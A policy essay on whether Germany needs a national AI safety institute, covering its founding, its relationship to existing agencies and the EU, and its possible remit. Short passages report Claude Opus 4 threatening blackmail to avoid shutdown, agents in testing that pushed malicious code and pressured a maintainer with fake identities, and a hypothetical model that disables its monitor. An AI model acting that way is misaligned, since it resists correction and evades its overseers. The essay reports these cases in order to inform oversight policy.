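# Should Germany have its own national AI safety institute?

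## What an AI safety institute does, and how Germany came to found one

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023. Germany's, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI, or AISI Deutschland), started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026, twelve weeks after the National Security Council decided to set it up. So far it consists of capacity contributed by two existing federal agencies, and the government has not yet settled its legal form or long-term budget.

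### The work of such an institute

Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks that could cause harm if the wrong person asked for them, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. They record how often the model succeeds, how much human help it needs and how it compares with its predecessors. The results are most useful before the model is released, while the developer can still change it and a government can still warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. To test that early, the institute needs pre-deployment access, which is a developer's permission to test a model before its release. The British institute owes much of its international reputation to this kind of testing, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

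Ministers can make little use of test scores until someone explains what follows from them. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) lists the tasks that recur in German proposals. The institute would write regular situation assessments for all federal ministries, evaluate frontier models systematically and do the research that both require. It would also help develop technical standards and work with partner institutes abroad. Shared standards matter for that work because institutes in different countries can compare their results only if they measure in the same way.

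An AISI differs from a regulator, which can demand documents, order a company to change a product and impose fines. An AISI normally has no such powers over developers and sees their unreleased models only if they agree. The German non-profit Kira began campaigning for a national institute in March 2025. Its *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, describes an independent scientific institute and rules out a regulatory authority. The German government made the same distinction when it opened AISI Deutschland.

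An AISI is not an academic institute either, although in Germany the names invite confusion. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has run an Institute for AI Safety and Security for years, and celebrated its opening on 22 November 2022 (DLR 2022). Its researchers, based in Sankt Augustin and Ulm, develop methods, algorithms and computing environments for AI that complies with standards and resists attack, with applications in autonomous vehicles and logistics, according to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*. Engineers there build safe systems for industry and public services, whereas the staff of an AISI examine models that other people have built, so that a government understands the models it has to deal with.

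Safety and security are harder to distinguish in German because *Sicherheit* means both. In English-language policy debate, "security" usually refers to attacks and deliberate misuse, and "safety" to harm that a system causes through its own faults or behaviour. That includes loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Germany put both words into the formal name and assigned safety to one of the two agencies involved and security to the other.

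### The Seoul statement and a two-year wait

The United States announced an institute in the same month as the United Kingdom, and Japan opened one in February 2024. Singapore, Canada and South Korea had theirs by the end of that year. Germany had none, but at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 it endorsed a Statement of Intent on cooperation in the science of AI safety. Pralle and colleagues quote its description of the institutes, which are to support safety research, "testing, and/or developing guidance" for AI systems that companies sell or the public can use. They summarise Germany's commitment as supporting the development of such institutes and nurturing networks between them.

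It is debatable how much this bound Germany. The digital industry association Bitkom, in *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), treats Seoul as an express German commitment and contrasts it with the country's lack of preparation. But the quoted wording is looser, since it sets no deadline and its "and/or" would allow a body that only writes guidance and never tests a model. For two years the government relied on the authorities it already had and on the one the EU was building in Brussels.

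Pressure for a separate body grew during 2025. A paper from that spring in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister praised the British institute for recruiting respected international experts very quickly, and urged Germany to follow as fast as possible. In October a group of researchers published a design under the name DAISI. It was broader than what the government later announced, and is distinct from the institute that now exists.

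### The BSI, the BNetzA and the AI Office

The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is Germany's cybersecurity agency and answers to the Interior Ministry. The BSI says that many of its teams study AI. Some study particular systems, such as those that recognise traffic signs, and others study general methods such as deep neural networks. The agency also contributes to standards bodies and holds a yearly workshop series with the association of Germany's technical inspection companies (TÜV) and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. These examples mostly concern whether an AI system is robust and secure in use. Assessing what a frontier model could do for an attacker requires different tests. The BSI also has enforcement powers in information security, which matters when developers decide what to show it.

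The government chose the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, as the central national authority for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. A German law, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act (KI-MIG), gives it this role. Market surveillance means checking that products on sale meet the legal requirements. A September 2025 draft of the law by the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, BMDS (2025), made the BNetzA responsible unless the law provided otherwise. Authorities that already supervised certain products under EU rules were also to supervise the AI connected with those products. The bill that the government submitted to the Bundestag also contained rules on cooperation between the authorities and on fines.

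The EU deadline for national laws implementing the AI Act was 2 August 2025. Germany missed it by ten months. The Bundestag passed its law on 11 June 2026 (*Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026), three days after the National Security Council had decided on the institute. Through the years in which Germany had no AISI, the BNetzA therefore did not yet have its full mandate under the AI Act. On the day of the vote, Bitkom welcomed the choice of the BNetzA as the central body in a network with other authorities and called the legal framework "long awaited" (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026).

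The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under Chapter V of the AI Act, including the companies that make the largest models. Neither agency supervises these companies as model makers. The Act classes the most capable models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and their providers have extra duties, including assessing and reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. Pralle and colleagues point out that the Act defines systemic risk by a significant impact on the Union market and by harm that can spread at scale along the value chain. The AI Office can evaluate models itself and enforce the rules. The BNetzA may ask the Commission to use these powers where its own market surveillance requires it.

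Together, the three bodies covered cybersecurity, products on the German market and model providers across the EU. None was specifically responsible for regularly telling the German government what the newest models could do and what that meant for the country. Bitkom pointed out this gap in its position paper, citing the new hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. The main dispute was whether the gap called for a new institute or only a larger BSI.

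### From the Council's decision to the opening

The National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided to found the institute on 8 June 2026. The institute was to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, strengthen cooperation with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards with them. According to The Decoder, its purpose is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany, and Pralle and colleagues also read the decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The next day, the Digital Minister, Karsten Wildberger, promised a body on the British model with "top expertise" (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026).

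Press reports of the decision differ on the institute's tasks. The summary of Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) includes reviewing laws for times of crisis among them. The summary seems to merge two items on one agenda. *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen* (2026), published a day earlier, describes the Council itself deciding on a review of Germany's supply and emergency laws. Later descriptions of AISI Deutschland do not mention any role in that review.

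The government began with what it calls a nucleus, a "virtual" institute made of existing BSI and BNetzA capacity, rather than wait for a building or a founding statute. The BSI handles security and the BNetzA handles safety. This is a quick way to begin, and France had done something comparable. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security joins four existing organisations and is not a separate legal entity, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. Germany's division of labour is a little odd, though. The BSI had years of technical work on AI behind it, while the BNetzA took on the safety of frontier models, including the risk that people lose control of them, in the same summer it took on the AI Act.

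In early August a BMDS spokesperson reportedly confirmed that the nucleus was operating and already in contact with the AI Office and with counterparts in France and the United Kingdom. The formal announcement came on 31 August. The dpa-AFX article *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the institute began its work without a photo call or ceremony.

The BMDS under Wildberger and the Interior Ministry under Alexander Dobrindt lead the institute jointly. The arrangement mirrors the nucleus, since the BSI belongs to Dobrindt's ministry. Invest in Berlin, the city's business-promotion service, summarised the federal announcement the next day in *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). According to the summary, the institute is a "think and do tank" and not a regulator, and its first job is to examine leading models for their cyber capabilities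 and, increasingly, for the danger of loss of control. An unsigned article from Fame Systems, *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), lists the official tasks more fully. Besides testing models, the institute is to analyse how AI affects security, advise the federal government on strategy and build national expertise. The government also expects it to strengthen Germany's "digital sovereignty", though that term could cover many things.

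This assignment is wider than the one in the June decision. The ministries justified the launch partly by citing recent publications on AI safety incidents, and partly by pointing to risks of losing control that they considered increasingly concrete. According to Pralle and colleagues, the ministries also want the institute to assess the opportunities of advanced AI as well as its risks, and to share security-relevant findings with business and civil society. A second phase is meant to expand the institute's subject matter and capacity, but the government has not said what the limits of the expanded mandate will be.

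### Berlin, for now

In June the government had left the location open, and several states and cities put themselves forward. The most determined was the Saarland, a small state on the French border that wants to shift from industry to technology. Its proposed site, Saarbrücken, had a good case on research grounds. Pralle and colleagues note that the city has two Max Planck Institutes as well as the cybersecurity research centre CISPA and the AI research centre DFKI. The BSI and the BNetzA also have branch offices there. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly covering the institute's rent for a time. The opposition Christian Democrats in the state parliament backed the bid, as did several research institutions in a letter. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag argued for Dresden and Darmstadt. In Bonn, the institute would have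 been beside the BSI's headquarters.

The government chose Berlin. Politico's technology newsletter reported this first, according to *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026), a report of 28 August, and the government confirmed it three days later. Pralle and colleagues cite reports that the government wanted the institute close to its own work and that the Chancellery took part in the decision along with the two lead ministries. They consider the choice sensible because an institute that briefs ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material, benefits from being near them. Germany moved the headquarters of its foreign intelligence service from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. They also think recruiting may be easier in Berlin.

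That reasoning is sound for an advisory body. It is weaker for a laboratory, whose evaluators need to work with security researchers more often than with ministers, and Saarbrücken or Munich could compete on those grounds. The location may not matter much while the institute is virtual. It will matter once there are new posts to fill, and the government has decided only on the first phase. The Saarland's economics minister said that he would have preferred a single decision on the whole institute, based on substantive criteria alone, and that the state would try again in the second phase. Germany has long spread its federal institutions across the country, so the state has some chance.

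The rest of the second phase is no clearer. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term legal structure. The announcement of 31 August did not state the number of posts or the budget, and the two ministries had not answered a press inquiry about either by the following day. On 27 October the Bundestag's news service reported in *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) that the government, in reply to a parliamentary question, said it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or finances, and would expand it step by step.

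## Is a national institute needed beside the EU AI Office and the BSI?

The case for AISI Deutschland has three premises: the German government needs its own technical judgement of frontier models; the AI Office, the BSI, the BNetzA and partner institutes abroad do not supply it; and a dedicated German body would. The third premise depends on staff, money and developers' willingness to cooperate, and the institute is only three months old, so there is little evidence for it yet. There is more evidence on the first two. The government explained its earlier arrangement to parliament in July 2025, and Anthropic's announcement of a new model nine months later gave evidence of how well that arrangement worked.

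### The government's reasons in July 2025

Bundesregierung (2025) is probably the clearest public account of what Germany relied on instead of a national AI safety institute. It is the federal government's written answer to thirty questions from the AfD, the largest opposition party, about AI systems that act autonomously. None of the questions mentioned such an institute.

The government mainly argued that the EU had already taken on the job. Under the Commission decision that set it up, the AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models, monitors unforeseen risks from these models and reports on them to the member states. Providers don't need approval to release a model on the market, but they must notify the Commission if it has systemic risk. The main indicator is the computing power used for training. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training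 took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The EU's code of practice also provides for external evaluations of models with systemic risk. The government planned no additional national rules on models.

The government interpreted the Seoul summit declaration in a similarly relaxed way. The participating states had declared they would promote cooperation in a safety network, and the government stressed that this network includes research programmes and other institutions, such as regulators, as well as safety institutes. On that reading, Germany could take part with its existing programmes and institutions. It had spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and responsible AI, and it gives €50 million a year to five university AI centres that do some of the same work. According to DPA, the BSI also took part in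 an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025.

The government told parliament that the BSI needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems effectively. The government also said it was considering a change to the BSI's governing law to grant these powers.

The government does not seem to have expressly rejected a national institute in any public statement from that period. When the AfD members asked whether it would set up a central testing body for systems that can modify themselves, it replied only that a coming law would assign market surveillance and that the ministries were still coordinating the draft.

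These are good reasons not to write German rules on AI models, but weaker reasons not to employ people in Germany who can test the models. A supervisor in Brussels checks whether a provider has met its duties under the Act. A minister deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new hacking tool needs different information, and usually needs it sooner.

### What the early advocates argued

*Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025) criticised the arrangement four months before the government described it. The paper, written for Kira, is the one from spring 2025 in the lobbying register that praised British recruitment. According to Kira, it went to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and economics on 17 March 2025, the day it appeared in the press.

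In their paper, Fox and Leicht argued that none of the possible substitutes was adequate. The AI Office has no mandate for national security, and its function as a regulator differs from that of a safety institute. The BNetzA was about to become a market surveillance authority, which is also a different role. The American and British institutes might share security-critical findings in time, but Fox and Leicht thought this hope could prove unrealistic, especially where the findings affected those countries' own interests. They also pointed to a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, that proposed an AI coalition of the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance. Germany would have no automatic place in it.

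Supporters' best argument for a national institute holds even if foreign institutes are willing to share their findings. A foreign institute that wants to pass on a sensitive finding has to know that someone in the German government can evaluate it and work out what to do. Otherwise the finding is of little use, and the foreign institute has less reason to send it.

They also made a point about diplomatic standing. Of the signatories of the Seoul statement, only Germany and Italy were then outside the international network of institutes. Germany took part at most indirectly, through the AI Office, whose position in the network was awkward because it is a regulator. This argument is weaker than the others, because a seat is worth having if the country contributes to the network, and an institute founded mainly to fill the seat would contribute little.

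### Claude Opus 4, a model nobody in Berlin was assigned to read about

The AfD's first question in July 2025 was whether the government had information about tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which a press report had described on 23 May. In the tests, the model had threatened to publish private information about a fictional employee to prevent its shutdown. By the AfD's account, it acted to protect itself in 84 percent of the scenarios. The government replied that it had no further information about the tests. It said it learns about general-purpose models from various sources and named one, the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

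This may not show much. Ministries often answer opposition questions briefly, and "no further information" may only mean no information beyond the article. Anthropic had also published its own account of the tests when it released the model, so officials could learn about them without special access.

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January, four months before Claude Opus 4, so it could not have covered that model. A yearly survey of published research is a sound basis for general AI policy, but it is no help with a model released last week. In 2025, Germany seems to have lacked people whose job was to read the developer's report, judge whether the tests were realistic and brief a minister. A handful of specialists can do this work without a laboratory.

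### Claude Mythos and the limits of being in contact

In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos but held back its general release, warning that the model could uncover vulnerabilities in operating systems. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to a preview version to check their own software. The first group included twelve technology companies, among them Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as about forty organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. US government agencies were reportedly involved too. Outside the United States, the British institute was the only government body to take part, according to *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a statement from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI.

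*Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that BSI president Claudia Plattner said the agency was in contact with Anthropic about the model, and that the BSI expected significant consequences for the cyber threat situation. Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities that Politico surveyed, only the BSI had been in contact with the company at all, and heise online noted that this contact had not gone beyond discussions. The BSI therefore had to warn the country about a model that it knew mainly from the manufacturer.

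The British institute was able to test Mythos with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. These figures reached German policy circles in a letter of 7 May from the KI Bundesverband, an association of more than 600 AI companies. In the letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität*, Rothe, Abbou and colleagues (2026) complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of what they could do.

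The letter partly undercuts its own complaint, because the British had published their results and anyone in Berlin could read them. But Germany could not investigate follow-up questions, because that requires access to the model. For example, a ministry might want to know whether Mythos does as well against the control software of German waterworks, or how much the result depends on the weak defences of a simulated network.

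Germany did have some access to the models. The Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* reports that the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy belonged to a team that tested Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model in collaboration with the two developers. The team built a benchmark, ExploitGym, to measure which kinds of vulnerability a model can exploit. Holz, one of the researchers, said that the models "cannot simply crack any system at will". Germany evidently already had some of the expertise a government would want for a sober assessment amid alarming headlines. But academic researchers choose their own questions and publish when they are ready, and advising ministers at short notice is not their job.

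The EU did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos model quickly either. It had pressed for access since April, for a long time without success, and Commission representatives travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get the model. The Decoder asked ENISA about this repeatedly over several days in June, but the agency could not comment.

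It is unclear whether the BSI ever received access to Mythos. DPA reported on 9 June that the government initially had no access and that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic, roughly the same situation as in April. Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026) reports that Anthropic also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries. The BSI may be among them, but there seems to be no public confirmation.

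In June 2026 the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June it allowed the company to release Mythos 5, the successor to the preview, to selected American firms (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, complained that Germany and Europe depended on the goodwill of the US government for access to the strongest models, according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. He was right about the dependence, which makes relying on partner institutes riskier because an American decision could cut off their access too, but a German institute would need the same goodwill.

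The Mythos episode is strong evidence that the existing bodies did not give the government its own judgement of a frontier model when it wanted one. The Digital Minister drew that conclusion when he said in June that the new institute should quickly test models such as Mythos. The episode is weaker evidence that a national institute would have solved this problem. Canada, France, Japan and several other countries had one, and if CERTAIN's account is correct, none of them took part at the start. The United Kingdom had an institute that a developer wanted to work with, which is rarer. The reports on the episode contain no example of a decision that Germany got wrong because it could not test the model. The harm was that for some weeks the government could not tell how large a risk it was running.

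### Would a larger BSI have been enough?

The obvious objection to a new institute is that the BSI was already responsible for AI security. No organisation seems to have published a full case for this objection, but the institute's supporters take it seriously. Bitkom wants the institute to avoid duplicating the work of the BSI and the BNetzA. Kevin Baum, a board member at CERTAIN who helped write the DAISI design, warned in CERTAIN's statement against a body that would "simply build another centre and contribute to fragmentation". He would prefer an umbrella organisation for existing institutions, with links to the two agencies, developers, industry and science.

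There is a good case for expanding the BSI. It has technical staff, works with classified material and was the only European authority in Politico's survey that had reached Anthropic. Expanding it would take a budget decision and perhaps an amendment to its governing law, but the BSI could hire fifty people to test AI models without a change to the Basic Law. The Bundesregierung's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) explains that such a change would be needed for a different plan, the coalition agreement's promise to make the BSI a "central agency" for cybersecurity. That plan concerns the division of powers between the federation and the states.

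One reply is that the BSI's enforcement powers may make developers wary, a worry that Pralle and colleagues extend to the BNetzA. The Mythos episode supports this only modestly, since Anthropic did talk to the BSI and the obstacle may have been caution about sharing the model with anyone. The other reply is that an information security agency is well suited to studying how a model breaks into computers, but much less suited to studying whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or would resist its operators' attempts to switch it off.

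The need for a separate body therefore depends on how much it is supposed to cover. If the government wanted only to know about hacking, which seems to have been the emphasis of the June decision, a well-funded department in the BSI would be enough and would probably have been quicker to set up. Since August the assignment has also included loss of control, which makes the objection to a separate body much weaker. The objection still has some force because the safety part of the assignment has, for now, gone to another existing agency, the BNetzA.

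### One European team instead of many national ones

Another objection is that the BSI is too narrow, but a European institute should fill the gap rather than a German one. Few people can test a frontier model well, and the developers want to hire them too. The British institute employs more than 250 staff, according to Bitkom. If every large member state built its own institute, they would compete for the same staff, and most would have small teams running similar tests on the same models. Much of that work would be redundant, since a model that can exploit a flaw in a common operating system can do so in both Berlin and Madrid. A single European team could run each test once and share the result with all 27 governments.

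The usual reply is a legal one. The EU treaties expressly leave national security to each member state, while the AI Act ties its definition of systemic risk to the Union market and, as Pralle and colleagues point out, does not refer to the exposure of any single member state. A model could in principle create a serious problem for one country, say through a weakness in software that mainly German utilities use, that would not count as a problem for the Union and that the AI Office would have no duty to look for.

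This reply rebuts the view that the AI Office makes a national capacity unnecessary, but it is a much weaker argument against pooling. Each government is responsible for its own national security, but governments often meet such responsibilities together. Member states could agree to found a joint testing body outside the AI Office and without its regulatory powers, and each could still draw its own conclusions from the results.

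Such a body could hire better people and buy more computing power than most members could alone, and it would speak for a market that developers cannot ignore. Its difficulties are mostly political. Governments would have to agree on a site, on contributions and on who may see which results, and a state would not want to share some of the most useful results with 26 others. The Mythos episode does not settle the matter. If ENISA got access, it did so after weeks of negotiation by the Commission, so the EU's influence helped but did not bring quick results.

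The disagreement narrows when testing and assessment are treated as separate jobs. Testing a model's capabilities takes scarce specialists and expensive equipment, and the results are useful everywhere. Assessing what those results mean for German hospitals, power grids and intelligence services takes knowledge of those systems and clearance to discuss them, and a small team in Berlin can do it better than a large one in Brussels. There is therefore a strong case for a national body to do assessment. The case for national testing rests on the lack of a joint European body and the worry that Germany will have little say in what others test if it cannot test anything itself.

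### The French solution

In February 2025, the French government announced a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) that brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, the national metrology and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. This addresses the duplication objection, because the staff stay where they are and there is no new administration to pay for. It also gives foreign institutes a single point of contact.

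The drawback is that nobody works primarily for INESIA. Each member has its own budget, head and priorities, and in a crisis they all have other work to do. A network like this can coordinate the experts it has, but it is poorly placed to attract experts whom none of its members would have hired anyway.

In its May letter, the KI Bundesverband asked for something still lighter: a national AI cyber task force of experts from business, science and the security authorities, who would analyse advanced models and develop ways to detect and repel attacks within a tight timetable. This would have suited the Mythos emergency well. But new models appear every few months, and a team that dissolves after one project must be reassembled for the next, without the working relationships that make developers willing to share anything.

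The German government has started with a nucleus of the same kind, and so far this concedes a good deal to the people who doubted that a new institution was necessary. But while INESIA includes a research institute, Inria, and a testing laboratory, the LNE, the German nucleus consists of two authorities with enforcement powers. CISPA, the DFKI and the Max Planck institute that helped test Mythos could all fill the role that Inria and the LNE have in France.

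## What should the institute study, and should it have powers?

In the nucleus, the BSI handles security, meaning attacks and misuse, and the BNetzA handles safety, meaning harm from a model's own behaviour. On opening day, the Rhein-Zeitung, a regional newspaper, illustrated the institute's work with two questions: how reliably an AI system works, and how best to protect it from attack and misuse.

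The distinction helps in designing tests. To test for misuse, an evaluator poses as a criminal and measures how much the model helps. To test for safety, the evaluator gives the model an honest task and watches for things nobody asked for, such as lying to the user or getting around a restriction. The remedies also differ. A developer can make misuse harder by filtering requests and checking who its customers are, but neither does much about a model that misbehaves for an honest customer.

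It is less helpful for dividing work between two agencies. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the British institute was testing them. Tech Policy Press reports that, in the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The BSI handles attacks on software, but this one came from the model's own behaviour, which is the BNetzA's subject. Biological weapons are even harder to assign, because helping someone make one is misuse and therefore counts as security, but the BSI's expertise is in computers. A permanent institute could put the necessary specialists in one team, whereas the nucleus has to coordinate them across two agencies.

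### A specialist laboratory or a broad public institution

Bitkom's paper proposes an institute that would study only the effects of frontier models on Germany's national security and sovereignty. The paper names four risks: offensive cyber capabilities, misuse to develop weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and mass manipulation. The institute would test current and forthcoming models under controlled conditions and aim for reproducible results. It would also research ways to make models safer and easier to control, and write situation reports for the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the relevant ministries. Others would remain responsible for defending the country against particular attacks.

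Bitkom would exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection, AI ethics, AI competitiveness and the expansion of data centres from the institute's remit. It deserves credit for excluding the last two, since many of its members would probably welcome official help with them. Fox and Leicht had proposed a similarly narrow remit in 2025, with at most three aims: spotting new trends early, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats to national security.

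Seven researchers from the DFKI, CISPA, the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Freiburg produced the DAISI concept of October 2025. According to CERTAIN, their guiding principle is "not to slow down, but to enable". Kevin Baum of the DFKI, one of the seven, prefers an umbrella structure that would also connect standards bodies, politicians and public administration. Martin Wählisch writes in Tech Policy Press that researchers at the DFKI want the remit to cover privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement.

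The best argument for the narrow design is what Bitkom calls mission discipline. An institute with a few technical tasks can build a reputation for doing them well, and it is harder for politicians to use for their own purposes. If it also had to take a position on software that sorts job applications, it would need different staff and would be drawn into disputes that laboratory work could not settle. Bitkom added in a statement of 9 June that others already deal competently with the excluded subjects. The division of duties under the AI Act gives this some support. According to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the agency's own account of its role, the financial regulator BaFin remains responsible for AI in its sector and the federal states' media authorities in theirs.

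Supporters of a broad remit can answer that an authority responsible for a subject may not be able to test a model. A data protection authority may have to judge whether a model repeats personal details from its training data, and for that it needs the kind of evaluator the institute hopes to hire. Most people will also encounter AI in a job application or a doctor's surgery long before anyone uses it against them in a cyberattack. Supporters can also point to Britain, where, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, the change from "safety" to "security" in the institute's name took civil society's concerns out of its scope and gave the people affected fewer ways to object.

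Bitkom's paper partly addresses this by letting other parts of government draw on the institute's technical expertise. According to the paper, British ministries already do this regularly. A data protection authority could then request a test without data protection becoming one of the institute's own subjects. Much of the disagreement would then be about whose requests the staff handle first. A small institute seems better off starting with the narrow list, since no other German authority is responsible for testing frontier models for these dangers.

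One item on the list, mass manipulation, is close to two of the subjects that Bitkom excludes. A model that can persuade many voters can probably also sell many people a worthless insurance policy. The second case is ordinary consumer protection, but an evaluator would run much the same experiment for both. Pralle and colleagues, summarising the German proposals, mention cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not manipulation.

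### The second phase follows neither design

The government plans to widen the institute's remit in the second phase, but the additions announced so far do not move it towards DAISI. The institute is to strengthen German resilience in AI and assess the opportunities of advanced AI. Assessing opportunities comes close to the work on competitiveness that Bitkom wanted to keep out, and there is no sign yet of a programme on employment, privacy or ethics.

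Studying AI's benefits is reasonable, since a minister who hears only about dangers gets poor advice. But the Digital Ministry is also responsible for promoting AI, and it may find good news more convenient. Wählisch warns that without stable funding and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings, the institute could become an extension of industrial policy. He cites the United States, where the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave more weight to innovation and American competitiveness. The British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and no law prevented this because ministers had set up the institute by their own decision. AISI Deutschland also began with a government decision, so a later government could change its course just as easily.

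Pralle and colleagues point to a more immediate problem with leaving the remit open. A developer deciding whether to show the institute an unreleased model wants to know if it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later take on regulatory work. The developer has far more reason to worry about new powers than about a wider range of research subjects. The government could remove that worry by ruling out new powers in law while leaving the list of subjects flexible.

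### Models that the AI Act may miss

Someone also has to decide which models to test for these risks. The obvious choice is the AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, because it already exists and has a threshold. Pralle and colleagues consider it too narrow for an institute concerned with national security, and give genome language models as an example of what it leaves out.

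Such a model learns from large collections of DNA sequences what is likely to come next, much as a chatbot's model does from text. It can then propose sequences of its own. This is useful in medicine and basic biology, but a sufficiently capable model might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

Under the Act, a model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that handles only DNA arguably cannot, and in that case its developer would not have the Act's duties for systemic risk, however dangerous the model was. The Act also exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research, which could exclude some genome models altogether. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to supervise models on which thousands of products depend and to leave laboratories alone, but a model with only one use can still help someone design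 a dangerous pathogen.

It is unclear whether Bitkom's design would cover a specialised genome model. Its list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction, but Bitkom wants the institute to test frontier models, and a genome model is not usually considered one. DAISI's wider interest in work, health and public services does not settle the question either, because those are areas where people use AI and the question is which types of model to cover. Pralle and colleagues want a definition of "frontier" that does not depend on today's model architectures and is not restricted to proprietary models, but they concede that a very wide reading of the term could overextend the institute.

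The institute would probably do better to start with a few severe harms and ask, for each, which models of any kind give a skilled person much more help than existing tools do. That would include a powerful genome model but exclude most specialised software. The drawback is that the institute would need biologists, either its own or on loan from a body such as the Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health institute.

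The institute does not need anyone's permission to test a genome model that its developer has published for download. If it finds a danger, however, the developer cannot recall the copies. A warning would be more useful to the health authorities and to the companies that make DNA to order, which can check what their customers are ordering, than to the developer.

### Why hardly anyone wants another regulator

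Pralle and colleagues, in a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argue that AISI Deutschland should have no regulatory powers. Bitkom agrees, as did Fox and Leicht in 2025. All three give the same reason, which is that developers need to trust the institute. A developer will show it an unreleased model if the developer expects to gain something, such as a competent second opinion on its safeguards, but its lawyers will weigh that gain against the risk that the institute's findings lead to an order or a fine.

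If the institute could compel access, it would in theory not need the developer's goodwill. Germany could hardly grant it that power, however, because the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so Germany might be able to grant a narrower power on that basis, but none of the main German proposals includes one. The BSI has said the institute is designed not to regulate or carry out market surveillance.

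That statement settles what the institute may do but leaves open how its two parent agencies may use what their staff learn there.

### A finding shared in confidence

Suppose a developer lets the nucleus test a model and mentions that, in long tasks, the model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, a problem the developer has not yet solved. This is a safety matter, so the people who hear of it work on the BNetzA's side of the nucleus. The BNetzA is also the market surveillance authority for many AI products, so a regulator has the information before anyone has decided to pass it on. Some of those products may run on an earlier version of the same model.

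Under Article 88(2) of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models where that is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act. If the BNetzA's inspectors were examining a product built on the model, they could make such a request. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, could then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and eventually require changes or impose a fine. Because the developer's own candour would have led to this, it would have a good reason to say less next time.

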